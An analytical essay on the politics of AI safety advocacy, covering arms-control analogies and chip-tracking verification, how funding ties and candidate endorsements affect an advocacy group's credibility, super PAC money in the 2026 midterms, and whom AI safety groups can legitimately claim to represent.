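Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compared a century of arms control agreements in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They concluded that an agreement's success depends on how horrible the weapon seems relative to its military value, and on practical matters such as whether states can agree on a clear limit and check that others respect it. Landmines met these conditions fairly well because they maim children long after a war, most armies could manage without them, and they are easy to recognise. Frontier AI is much harder to restrict because it is very useful, its worst harms have not happened, and officials cannot tell from outside a data centre what its chips are computing.

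The ozone treaty shows how much independent evidence helps. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years, although countries were declaring almost no production. Using data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China without needing an admission from China or access to its territory. Emissions fell again soon afterwards.

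Air sampling can't detect a secret training run, so the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty relies on tracking chips. This is feasible because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. Chip tracking is a good way to verify today's largest training runs, but it becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. It also needs the cooperation of the countries that already have the chips, so at least for verification, getting those few countries to join matters more than getting a hundred others.

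### Watching the states outside

The main disagreement is over whether a partial agreement changes the conduct of a state that hasn't joined. American landmine policy allows a better test than anyone seems to have run. The 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines but left anti-vehicle mines legal, so researchers could compare how the United States bought, used and exported each kind before and after the treaty. If it became more restrained only with anti-personnel mines, and only after 1997, the ban would be part of the reason. If its policy on both kinds followed the same course, budgets and changes in warfare would be a better explanation.

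Companies may respond to a treaty even when their governments stay out. Supporters of the mine ban won a treaty against cluster munitions in 2008, also without the United States. In 2016 Textron, the last American company making cluster bombs, stopped, citing the difficulty of getting political approval for foreign sales. Several European investors had already dropped its shares. The United States still sent old cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. Frontier AI developers need new investment and foreign customers far more than an army with large stockpiles does, so this kind of pressure could affect them more.

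Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers a way to test whether rules made without the US government can change what American companies do at home. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Researchers could check whether the signers apply the code's tests to models that they use internally or sell only outside Europe. If they do, the code has changed what they do in the United States. If they test only what they sell to Europeans, the middle powers would need much more leverage than access to their own markets. Simply comparing the signers with Meta would prove little, because most of the signers had already published safety frameworks.

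Evidence about governments will take longer. Finnemore and Sikkink studied how states justify themselves, and treated American explanations of the need for mines in Korea as a sign that Washington recognised the norm against them. By that standard, an official who argues that one particular model deserves an exemption from international tests has conceded more than one who dismisses the tests as global government. But the United States explained itself over Korea for years and then dropped its geographic limits on using mines, so researchers should give more weight to what a state does when compliance becomes burdensome. Before any agreement among willing states takes effect, they could choose and record measures such as how long American and Chinese developers test a model before release.

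## Do ties to a company or party cost a group its credibility?

Few legislators can check an AI safety group's warning that a model is dangerous, so they have to decide how far to trust the group. They can reasonably ask whether it would have given the same warning regardless of the facts.

### Why unexpected support persuades more

A chip company's opposition to export controls is weak evidence that the controls are bad, because the company would lose sales under good controls as well as bad ones. If the same company supported the controls, that would be stronger evidence that they were good.

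Support for a proposal can be much stronger evidence that it is good when it comes from a group that usually opposes such proposals than from one that usually supports them. Suppose, as an invented example, that listeners give a proposal a 0.5 probability of being good. The usual supporter backs 80% of good proposals of this kind and 60% of bad ones, while the usual opponent backs 40% of good ones and 5% of bad ones. If the first group backs the proposal, listeners should raise the probability to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.60), or 0.57. If the second backs it, they should raise it to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 0.89.

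| Speaker | Probability that the proposal is good if the speaker backs it | If the speaker rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual supporter | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Usual opponent | 0.89 | 0.39 |

The usual supporter is most informative when it rejects a proposal, so a group funded by Anthropic should be more persuasive when it criticises one of the company's bills than when it praises one. The usual opponent's support is more informative than the usual supporter's, but a campaign can't count on it, because this opponent backs fewer than a quarter of all proposals.

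Surprising support is also much less persuasive if listeners suspect an arrangement. If they think there is a 50% chance that somebody has secretly paid the usual opponent to behave like the usual supporter, the opponent's backing raises the probability only to 0.65. A conservative group that secretly took money from safety donors would risk this loss of credibility even if it sincerely held its views.

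Legislators also learn less from a company's endorsement when they expect it. Anthropic's support for SB 53 stood out because the industry had mostly fought such bills. The company has since asked for regulation many times, so its support for another bill is less informative. The MisAnthropic Statement's charge of self-serving lobbying also gives legislators a reason to ask whom the bill would hurt. Support from Meta would now be much more surprising.

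EGAP's *How to Handle Rumors* describes experiments in which the political scientist Adam Berinsky tested whether an unlikely speaker could counter the false rumour that President Obama's 2010 health law would create "death panels" to decide who deserved care. Some participants read only the rumour, while others also read a correction from a Republican politician, who had nothing to gain by defending Obama's law. The correction made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to reject the rumour. The experiments also confirmed that repeating a rumour to debunk it can reinforce it, so an unlikely ally of AI safety groups would probably do better to make a positive case than to spend time denying accusations.

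### The cost of endorsing a candidate

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested whether this could affect the journal's reputation. In the summer of 2021, 4,260 American adults took part in an online experiment. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the rest read about the journal's new visual design. Everyone then rated *Nature* and chose where to get information about vaccines and new COVID variants.

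*Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden reduced Trump supporters' trust that the journal was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and their trust that it was unbiased by 0.63. Among Biden supporters, these measures rose by only 0.11 and 0.05, and the second increase was not statistically significant. In an audience split evenly between the two camps, average trust that the journal was well informed would fall by about 0.37 standard deviations.

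The endorsement also reduced the share of Trump supporters who asked for *Nature*'s article on vaccines, from 37% to about 23%. It slightly lowered their trust in American scientists in general, but had almost no effect on what participants thought of Biden or Trump.

Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust in *Nature* as those who were already sure it had made one. The surprised supporters seem to have learned something new about the journal and revised their opinion of it. A group known for neutrality therefore has the most trust to lose. Public First's super PACs exist to support candidates, so nobody will be surprised when they do. An institute that tests models for dangerous capabilities could lose a lot of trust by endorsing even one candidate.

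Participants rated the journal immediately after reading about the endorsement, and Zhang did not survey them again, so the effect may have faded. Zhang also doubts that an endorsement by a less famous organisation would damage trust in scientists generally. But if one AI safety group's endorsements did damage trust in the others, those groups would have a legitimate interest in whom it endorsed.

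Campaigning for a policy appears much safer than endorsing a candidate. Zhang contrasts the result with an experiment by John Kotcher and colleagues (2017), who found that scientists who advocated climate policies lost little or no credibility. A research group can probably call for independent audits of AI models without alienating one party's supporters, but it should let others tell voters which candidates support those audits.

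### What happens when a group names its funder

In the best-known experiment on declared funding, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave each of 269 American specialists in internal medicine summaries of three clinical trials of invented drugs. They varied each trial's rigor and funding source, as The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* explains. Some summaries named a large drug company as the funder, some named the US government's medical research agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and some named no funder. When a company had paid for the trial, the lead author also had financial ties to it, according to NEJM Clinician.

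The doctors judged company-funded trials to be less rigorous and had less confidence in them. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high for a company-funded trial as for an NIH-funded one. The trials were equally good as described, so the doctors were marking them down because of who funded them. That could still be rational, because companies have sometimes hidden unfavourable data, and a reader cannot tell from a summary whether this has happened.

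Two later European experiments did not find this penalty. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave 354 French general practitioners one summary each, drawn from 75 real company-funded trials. Naming the funder raised confidence in the conclusions by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Naming the authors' financial interests as well lowered it by 0.4 points. Neither change was statistically significant. The researchers designed the trial to detect only large effects, so it cannot rule out a modest penalty.

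For *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019), Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues sent 395 Dutch psychiatrists a summary of a trial of an invented antipsychotic drug. The psychiatrists rated the summary's credibility at 4.64 out of 10 when it declared company funding and 4.76 when it did not, a negligible difference. When asked directly, they strongly agreed that a drug company can influence a study's results.

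The number of summaries each doctor read may explain the conflicting results. Kesselheim's participants read three and could see that the funders differed, while the French and Dutch doctors read only one. A funder may matter more when a reader can compare it with another. If so, a safety group that discloses a gift in its annual report might lose little trust until an opponent compares the group with one that refuses such gifts.

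The Dutch result also challenges the theory of surprising endorsements. By that theory, a company-funded trial that finds a new drug no better than an old one should be especially believable, because the company wanted the opposite result. The psychiatrists rated unfavourable results 0.81 points more credible than favourable ones, but they gave unfavourable results no extra credibility when a company had paid for the trial. Even experts who know that funding can bias research do not always make the calculation in the invented example.

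### The missing experiment on AI groups

Published tests of AI safety messages have mostly varied the argument, not the speaker. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested themes with 1,063 respondents and found that risks to jobs and children motivated people most and existential risk least. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) compared liberals with conservatives. The argument that AI is "dehumanizing" did well with both, and conservatives worried more about China. These results can help a group decide what to say, but not whether a union leader, an Anthropic employee or a Republican senator should say it.

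A *Politico* poll in April 2026 asked 2,035 American adults to choose between imaginary candidates with different backers. TokenPost reported that a candidate whose backers wanted weaker AI rules did worse than one whose backers wanted stricter oversight. Respondents may simply have preferred the second candidate's policy. The poll would have been more relevant to Public First if it had included a candidate whose backers wanted strict rules but had taken an AI company's money.

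Voters seem to dislike AI campaign money in general. The headline of an October article in Common Dreams, *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026), compares it unfavourably with money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby. A voter who objects to "AI cash" could easily object to Anthropic's $40 million without asking what Anthropic wanted in return.

### Officials may want a biased adviser

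Voters often come across a group in an advertisement that ends with an unfamiliar name. A senator's aide, by contrast, can find out who a lobbyist works for, remember what the lobbyist said last year and ask a rival for a second opinion. Officials can therefore allow for a lobbyist's known bias, and may even find it useful.

Calvert (1985) showed in *The value of biased information* that a rational decision maker should sometimes prefer advisers who share their leanings. Suppose an official is 80% sure that a plan to loosen AI rules is good and will go ahead unless that confidence falls below 50%. If a safety group that rejects 60% of good plans and 95% of bad ones opposes this one, the official's confidence falls only to 72%, and the plan goes ahead. If a pro-technology adviser who rejects just 5% of good plans and 40% of bad ones objects instead, it falls to 33%, and the plan stops. The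 numbers are invented, but they show why an open-minded official might sensibly listen to a friend and ignore a critic.

Myers (1998) applied the idea to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*. An unexpected warning from a biased adviser alerts leaders to a danger before they act, and leaders who will have to answer for a failure have good reason to value that. By the same reasoning, groups with a record of supporting AI are well placed to tell a Republican administration that one model is too dangerous to release. The argument also supports Leicht's case for having some advocates close to each party.

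Expertise can make up for bias, up to a point. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a leader can consult an adviser who shares their politics, a better-informed but more biased expert, or both. As the expert's bias grows, the leader may first drop the loyal adviser to keep the expert truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader drops the expert. Anthropic may be in the expert's position in Washington, since it knows a great deal about its own models and its commercial interest is obvious. A small safety group with close ties to the company would share its apparent bias but have less to teach officials.

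These are theories, and they assume that officials know which way an adviser leans, so they don't justify hiding a donor. An aide who discovers an undisclosed tie after the vote will have misjudged the group's earlier advice and may not return its calls.

### Two networks and their donors

Public First Action's transfers of undisclosed money to its super PACs grew from the $5.5 million that Transformer found in spring 2026 to $24.3 million. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found filings showing $15.4 million going to the network's Democratic super PAC, $7.9 million to its Republican one and $1 million to the one that can support either party. Given the restriction on Anthropic's gifts, other donors presumably supplied this money.

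Some donors gave to the super PACs directly and appeared in their filings. Transformer counted six in the spring, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and others with links to effective altruism and the Bay Area's AI safety community. The largest donor, Berkeley researcher Michael Cohen, had given $500,000. Cohen told Transformer that routing money through a non-profit "seems pretty standard", and that he gave in response to OpenAI-linked spending. Public First Action said its general policy was not to comment on its donors.

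Cohen is right that the practice is common, and donors can have decent reasons for staying anonymous, such as a job at a company whose lobbying they oppose. But the group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue and accuses Leading the Future of hiding its real aims, so opponents can easily respond by pointing to the group's own anonymous donors.

Leading the Future names its main donors. Koltai found $125 million in its filings from Greg Brockman of OpenAI, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. The group deserves only limited credit for this disclosure, because super PACs have to report their donors, but it still helps voters. Its network ran one advertisement saying that a Democrat in Utah "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". A voter who looks up the funding of both will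 find the same few donors. Public First's sister super PACs also appealed to Trump's supporters in one race and his critics in another, but a voter who looks up their funding will find a non-profit and be unable to trace the money further. None of these advertisements mentioned AI.

Leading the Future is not fully open about its funding either. Brockman donates in a personal capacity, which lets OpenAI say it is staying out of the midterms. Transformer reports that the AI company Perplexity, whose government contracts bar it from election spending, gave $100,000 through a technically separate company. Leading the Future also funds a non-profit, Build American AI, that almost certainly has undisclosed donors. In October, The Intercept reported that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super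 PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules, and Leading the Future did not respond when The Intercept asked for comment.

### Funding as a weapon

Safety groups are attacked over money from opposite directions. Critics of corporate power treat them as part of the AI industry. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) adds Anthropic's gifts to the money from Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, for a total of more than $180 million, and describes it all as an open effort to elect candidates who will advance the donors' preferred policies. That is unfair to Anthropic, given the restriction on its gifts, but readers are unlikely to study the terms of a donation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) mentions the restriction but still covers both networks under a headline about a single lobby trying to buy the election.

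Conservatives and some technology investors more often describe AI safety as a front for effective altruists. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon fellows in Congress. Critics said the arrangement pushed Congress to focus on distant catastrophes instead of present harms. David Sacks's attacks on the movement also come from this camp, as do claims that Humans First is a fake grassroots group.

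In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, seeking evidence of links to him. One subpoena went to Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said that it also demanded private messages about SB 53. OpenAI answered that it was fair to ask who funded Encode, because Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case. Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode. A small group has to pay lawyers to deal with such a demand even if it has no ties to disclose.

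Encode and Humans First answered these attacks by denying that they took the money in question. Encode has also published a rule against corporate gifts, which lets outsiders catch it if it breaks the rule. Public First Action says it is amplifying the public's demand for safeguards in an election that its opponents are "trying to buy". This may be a good reason to raise money, but it does not show where the money came from.

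The critics have a fair point about groups that share a funder. In the first invented example, backing from two independent usual supporters would raise the probability that a proposal is good to 0.64. If one donor had chosen both groups because they always agree, the second group's backing would add nothing and the probability would stay at 0.57. Backing from ten AI safety groups funded by the same foundation is therefore weaker evidence than backing from ten independent groups. The shared funding matters most when the groups offer opinions about risks nobody has measured, and much less when they point to something others can check, such as the wording of a bill or a test that another laboratory has repeated.

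### Remedies with evidence behind them

Of the ways a group can offset suspicion about its ties, doing more rigorous work has the strongest evidence. In Kesselheim's experiment, the odds that a trial would persuade a doctor to prescribe were about three times as high if it was highly rigorous as if it was moderately rigorous. Company funding lowered the odds by less, but it did so at every level of rigour, so good methods could more than make up for the suspicion without removing it. The researchers called disclosure important and also recommended "more fundamental strategies", including open data and independent review. An AI safety group could publish the full questions and results of its polls and ask a critic to review its technical reports before release.

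Zhang's experiment also gives good support for keeping researchers out of elections. Giving a policy group and a super PAC separate names may not be enough when the same person runs both, as Brad Carson does. A Republican who resents the super PAC's advertisements then has an obvious reason to distrust the policy group's papers.

The case for early disclosure relies on an analogy with public health messages written by AI. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) tested such messages with 1,500 people. When the source disclosed the use of AI at the start, people found the message less credible and remembered 17% less of it, but they kept their trust in the institution. When they found out afterwards, they trusted the source much less. An undisclosed donor is more serious than an undisclosed writing tool, so late discovery could plausibly do more damage. Public First Action would do well to name its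 large donors before a leak or a court case reveals them.

No one has tested whether refusing all company money makes a group more credible. The doctors in Kesselheim's study trusted NIH-funded trials most, which suggests that a respected public funder can add credibility, but few AI safety advocates could take government money and remain free to criticise the government. Encode's policy of refusing company money deprives critics of one argument, and may be worth keeping for that reason alone.

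A survey experiment could settle much of this fairly cheaply. Researchers would show every participant the same argument for independent audits, attributed to the same invented group, and randomly vary whether the group was described as funded by small donors, a foundation or an AI company. Some participants would learn about the funding from the group itself and others from an opponent's attack. The versions would also vary in whether the group endorsed a Democrat, a Republican, one of each or nobody, and whether it criticised its own funder. Participants would rate the group, decide whether to sign a real petition for audits, and answer again a month later.

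Researchers need about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The French trial had 118. Testing whether Democrats and Republicans react differently by that amount takes about four times as many people, or nearly 1,600 in each group. There are too few congressional staff for that, but several hundred state legislative aides could rate a policy memo with and without its funder's name. If aides cared less about the name than voters did, an advocacy group could reasonably accept a declared tie for its work with officials and leave the public campaign to others without such ties.

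## Whom do AI safety groups speak for?

An AI safety group can be right about a danger, and even popular, without having the standing or permission to speak for the people exposed to it. If a group privately persuades a minister to require tests of dangerous models, the tests may prevent a disaster, and most voters may like them. A citizen could still ask why this group had access to the minister and others didn't. That is a question about legitimacy, and the people who would have decided differently are the hardest to satisfy.

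### Three sources of legitimacy

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished between input and output legitimacy. Decisions have input legitimacy when citizens take part and governments respond to them, and output legitimacy when the policies work. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on the quality of the process in between. Her paper *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* sums up the three as government by, for and with the people.

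In *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, Schmidt and Wood (2019) judge a process by whether decision makers answer for what they do, share information, include a range of people, and are open to outside groups. These standards can conflict. Including more groups can make a process less fair if most of the newcomers are businesses.

Many scholars assume that good results can offset a lack of public participation, and that citizens will tolerate bad results from a policy they approved. Good procedure can't replace participation or results, so a group that publishes its donors and minutes still has to involve the public or achieve something useful. Bad procedure can discredit both, and a group caught hiding a donor may taint a good law it supported.

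AI safety groups find it hard to base their legitimacy on results because nobody can count catastrophes that never happened. Schmidt and Wood argue that procedure is especially important where results are uncertain in the short term. This applies to safety groups, so they need participation and fair procedure more than a vaccination charity does.

### Answering to someone

Nobody elects an advocacy group. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, define accountability as a relationship in which some people have a recognised right to hold others to a standard, judge them by it and punish them if they fail. On one view this right belongs to the people a decision affects, and on another to whoever gave the decision-maker its power. The World Bank answers to the states that created it, and its critics complain that it doesn't answer to the poor people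 its loans affect. Because the two views differ on who holds the right, the Bank and its critics can each sincerely call the other unaccountable.

Most advocacy groups do badly on both views. Activists start them on their own initiative, so nobody has delegated power to them. Grant and Keohane write that few have clear procedures for answering to anyone except donors and members. An AI safety institute without members answers mainly to its donors.

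Reputation is a weaker check on AI safety groups than on groups whose claims can be measured. In 1995 Greenpeace claimed that Shell's Brent Spar oil installation, which the company planned to dump at sea, contained 5,000 tons of oil. After a campaign that badly hurt Shell, Greenpeace admitted that it had greatly overestimated the amount, and an independent body later broadly confirmed Shell's figure. An AI safety group that exaggerates the probability of human extinction runs less risk of exposure, because no inspector can measure that probability the way inspectors could measure the oil.

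Grant and Keohane worried less about advocacy groups than about states because the groups had little power, but they thought the problem would grow as the groups became stronger. By that reasoning, a protest group with a few hundred volunteers can be fairly informal, while a group as rich as Public First Action should meet a much higher standard of accountability.

### Ngo's warning about power

Richard Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), which he wrote while working at OpenAI, calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking". He means that it tends to act in ways that increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, tries to control how developers shape AI systems' values, and favours people who share its worries for jobs and grants. Every effective group does some of this.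 Ngo thinks the AI safety community does more of it than most because its members feel great urgency, judge actions by their consequences and focus on elites.

Outsiders can't check an AI safety group's motives, and a selfish group would do many of the same things. So outsiders judge the group's proposals partly by who would gain power from them, and resist. Ngo's examples of this resistance include attacks on billionaire funding and the rise of a movement for open-source AI. He expected the struggle to get harder as AI became more important and attracted people who are very good at winning power.

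He recommends putting more effort into legitimacy, for example by informing the public and designing ways to stop anyone from gaining too much power through AI. He would also have advocates care less about whether decision makers already worry about AI and more about whether they would respond sensibly in a crisis. He thinks advocates should stop seeing it as their job to "ensure" a good outcome, because that mindset leads them to try to control everyone who might spoil the plan.

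Some readers objected that AI safety is not a single community, since it includes academics with no links to the Bay Area and organisations that oppose each other. Ngo answered that these differences look much smaller from outside, and that most proposals for regulation would give safety people a say over which models companies may release. He is probably right about how the field looks, but the objection matters when assigning blame, because a university researcher has no control over a super PAC's donors.

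A later reader gave the post a score of zero, arguing that American elections will polarise any prominent issue. Advocates need prominence to pass laws, so they can't escape this trade-off by behaving better. This is a good objection to the hope that legitimate groups will avoid a backlash, but the people affected still deserve a say, even if including them wins no votes.

The advice about competence has a different weakness, because a capable official who mainly wants to beat China may race more effectively. Ngo assumes that capable people will grow more worried as the evidence improves, and in 2026 many did. But President Trump's continued opposition to strong rules shows that people can worry about AI without supporting limits on it.

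### A small, wealthy and closed field

Transformer described the protesters at the March 2026 rally in San Francisco as mostly men and nearly all white. One rally is a poor sample, but in a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about two years earlier, the most common criticisms of the field were that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular. One respondent, Daniel Filan of METR, compared the field's part in founding leading AI companies to climate activists founding the three biggest oil companies.

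Who works in AI safety may affect what the field works on. Few women work in it, especially in technical jobs, although a 2025 poll found women more than twice as concerned about AI as men. Transformer also cites a UN report that jobs held mostly by women are almost twice as likely to have high potential for automation. A field with more women might have taken job losses more seriously, and earlier. Dependence on AI wealth narrows the field further, because groups have less reason to listen to people who can't fund them.

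The gap between countries is wider. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found that only 26.8% of the African states measured had taken any concrete action on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, and that none had a dedicated safety institute. The paper's priorities include election deepfakes, lost jobs, scarce computing power and dependence on foreign companies. It also calls for an African AI Safety Institute and an early warning system with tests in at least 25 African languages. Western groups could support both without giving up their own concerns, and a model whose safeguards fail in Hausa or Amharic is a problem for everyone.

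Safety advocates can reply that they speak from expertise. A structural engineer who sees a crack in a bridge doesn't need a vote to warn drivers. The public seems to accept a version of this argument. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans most trust independent experts, outside both government and the AI industry, to regulate AI. Groups that take money from an AI company may not count as independent. Expertise also justifies giving a warning more than it justifies choosing the remedy. The engineer knows whether the bridge is safe, but drivers and taxpayers should have a say in whether to close it for a year.

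Advocates also speak for people who have not been born. Theories of participation start from the idea that people know their own interests best and care about them most. Future people can't speak for themselves, so they depend on others to do it. Of Grant and Keohane's models, the trustee is the closest to this role. A trustee uses independent judgement and is accountable for whether that judgement served the purpose of the office.

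Future people can't appoint or dismiss a representative, so anyone can claim to speak for them, including an investor who says they would want faster cures for disease. Such a claim is a good reason to put future people's interests on the agenda, but it doesn't settle what those interests require. Advocates should have to defend their view of what they require to people who can challenge it.

### Agreement with a poll

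AI safety groups can fairly say that most Americans want more regulation of AI. In Navigator Research's October 2026 poll, 66% wanted more, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Support for more regulation was 74% among Democrats, 56% among independents and 61% among Republicans. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65% thought the government had done too little.

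In a September poll of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

Views differ more between countries. When Pew surveyed 25 of them in 2025, a median of 55% of people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The share ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece, and was 44% in the United States. Median trust was 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. An American group that asks the US government to set rules for the world is therefore asking for something many people abroad would not choose.

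None of these results gives a particular group a mandate for a particular law. Support for "more regulation" covers many policies. If the 66% divided equally between audits of frontier models, rules for children's chatbots and limits on data centres, each would be the first choice of only 22%. Poll results also differ when the question mentions a downside. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents split over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries.

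People may also hold an opinion without caring much about it. Alex Bores's new organisation commissioned a survey of 1,502 registered voters in September. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports that voters of both parties wanted the public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future, but AI came last of the 13 issues in the survey.

Voters also disagree about whom to trust to regulate AI. Balara (2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten favoured careful development but respondents were divided over who should regulate it. In Labow's poll, 39% trusted neither party on AI, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. A group that allies itself with one party can't cite these polls as evidence that the public supports its choice.

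A mandate also requires that the people who gave it can withdraw it. Unlike voters, who can remove a legislator who misreads them, survey respondents can't dismiss a group that quotes the survey. Groups can honestly say "most people want more regulation, and we think this bill would provide it", but "the people demand this bill" is a much larger claim.

### Consulted or only listed

A senator who receives a letter with 20 signatures can tell that 20 leaders agreed to it, but their members may never have heard of it. Some leaders approve a finished text, some see a draft early enough to change it, and some put the position to a vote of their members. The senator can't tell from the signatures which of these happened.

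A union's signature can carry more input legitimacy than a think tank's because union members elect their leaders and can replace them. But those elections add little legitimacy in practice if the leader signed without telling anyone. The September letter to the Senate gave catastrophic risk priority over children's safety. The family and children's groups that signed may have been happy with this, but we would also expect that priority if AI safety groups had written most of the letter and then looked for signatures.

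International processes raise the same problem with governments in place of union leaders. In July 2026, before the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva, two networks of civil society groups declared that "the emerging AI order lacks legitimacy". CIPESA's *Joint Statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) gives the text. The networks complain that communities in the Global South, meaning broadly the world's poorer countries, supply labour, minerals, land and water for AI without any power to shape it. Their demands include:

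- a moratorium on selling or using systems that seriously threaten human rights, such as spyware, remote biometric recognition and autonomous weapons;
- a binding UN treaty on the conduct of multinational companies;
- money from countries that have profited most, to build AI infrastructure in developing countries;
- a publicly owned global computing facility.

The statement does not mention AI escaping human control. The computing facility it proposes would also widen access to computing power, which some safety groups want governments to restrict. A safety group that claims to speak for humanity has to account for people who ask for something else when they speak for themselves. Their demands do overlap in places. By the end of the month, five civil society coalitions, including both networks, wanted the Dialogue's summary to call for bans or moratoria on several uses of AI. The uses listed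 in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) include systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological or nuclear threats.

Governments of developing countries share part of the complaint. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) and said a handful of large economies could not decide its rules alone. But these governments also buy some of the systems that the networks want to stop. Segun and colleagues describe activists' fears that the authorities in Zimbabwe and Uganda will use facial recognition against critics. An ambassador who represents a country against foreign companies can still be a poor representative of the citizens its government watches.

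The same question applies to the two networks. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* puts their membership at 45 and 26 organisations, and nobody elected those organisations either. CIPESA, an African member, writes that the statement reflects concerns from its own research, and both networks had sent submissions to the UN in April. This suggests that members worked on the demands and did not merely lend their names. It is weaker evidence that the demands reflect what miners or content moderators want.

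### How the strategies compare

| Strategy | Do those affected take part? | Is the process open and fair? | Are the results good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Hardly, since founders and investors have the final say | Only if the group publishes the terms of the tie | Useful technical rules, but weak promises when safety is expensive |
| One government | Through elections at home, but not abroad | Private advice usually excludes rivals | Fast action that a successor can reverse |
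| One party | Its voters do, though few vote on AI alone | Elections are open, but their funding may not be | Laws if the party wins and keeps its interest |
| Broad coalition | Potentially more than in any other strategy | Depends on who drafts and who can refuse | Better evidence for blocking laws than for passing them |
| Multilateral process | Governments do, and some organisations | Open rules, but uneven access | Shared science and few limits so far |
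| Many separate groups | More kinds of people, each through a different group | Hard to judge if the groups share donors | Depends on whether they undercut each other |

A broad coalition has the best claim to input legitimacy, but it can lose this advantage if it lists members without consulting them. An alliance with a company has the weakest claim, so it has to rely on full disclosure and good results. Elected governments have a much better claim at home, but a group that helps Washington make rules for the whole world should still acknowledge that most of the people affected had no vote in US elections.

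### Better practice, and how to test it

A coalition could publish a short note with each joint statement on who drafted the statement, who saw a draft, what changed as a result and which groups declined to sign. This would cost almost nothing. Groups with larger budgets could pay organisations of affected people for their time and give them a vote on at least one demand before the text is final. The payment should not oblige these organisations to endorse the result.

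Citizens' assemblies would give a more informed picture of public opinion than polls do, because randomly chosen people would hear evidence and consider trade-offs before giving an opinion. Whoever picks the expert witnesses could steer the result, so critics of AI safety should help pick them. AI safety groups also need a public way to receive complaints and correct errors, especially when they can't prove their main warning.

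In requests published by the Global Network Initiative, the five coalitions ask the UN for regional and online consultations, help with visas, and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels. They also want more direct contact with governments, which would matter more than speaking slots because diplomats rarely rewrite a text after a three-minute speech.

Researchers could test whether a coalition consults affected groups by comparing drafts of its statements. If those groups ask for twenty changes over several statements and get none, the coalition is only collecting signatures. Researchers could also ask randomly chosen members of the organisations that signed whether they knew about the demand and agreed with it. After the second Dialogue in May 2027, they could check whose wording entered the "common understandings", and whether Southern civil society proposed any of it before any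 government did.

An experiment could separate a group's legitimacy from the popularity of its policy. Participants would read about a group that helped write an AI law. Some would read that it had consulted the people affected, some that it had only listed their organisations as supporters, and some neither. The most useful answers would come from participants who dislike the law. If consultation makes them more willing to accept the group's role while they still oppose the law, it has added legitimacy that a poll of supporters could not detect.
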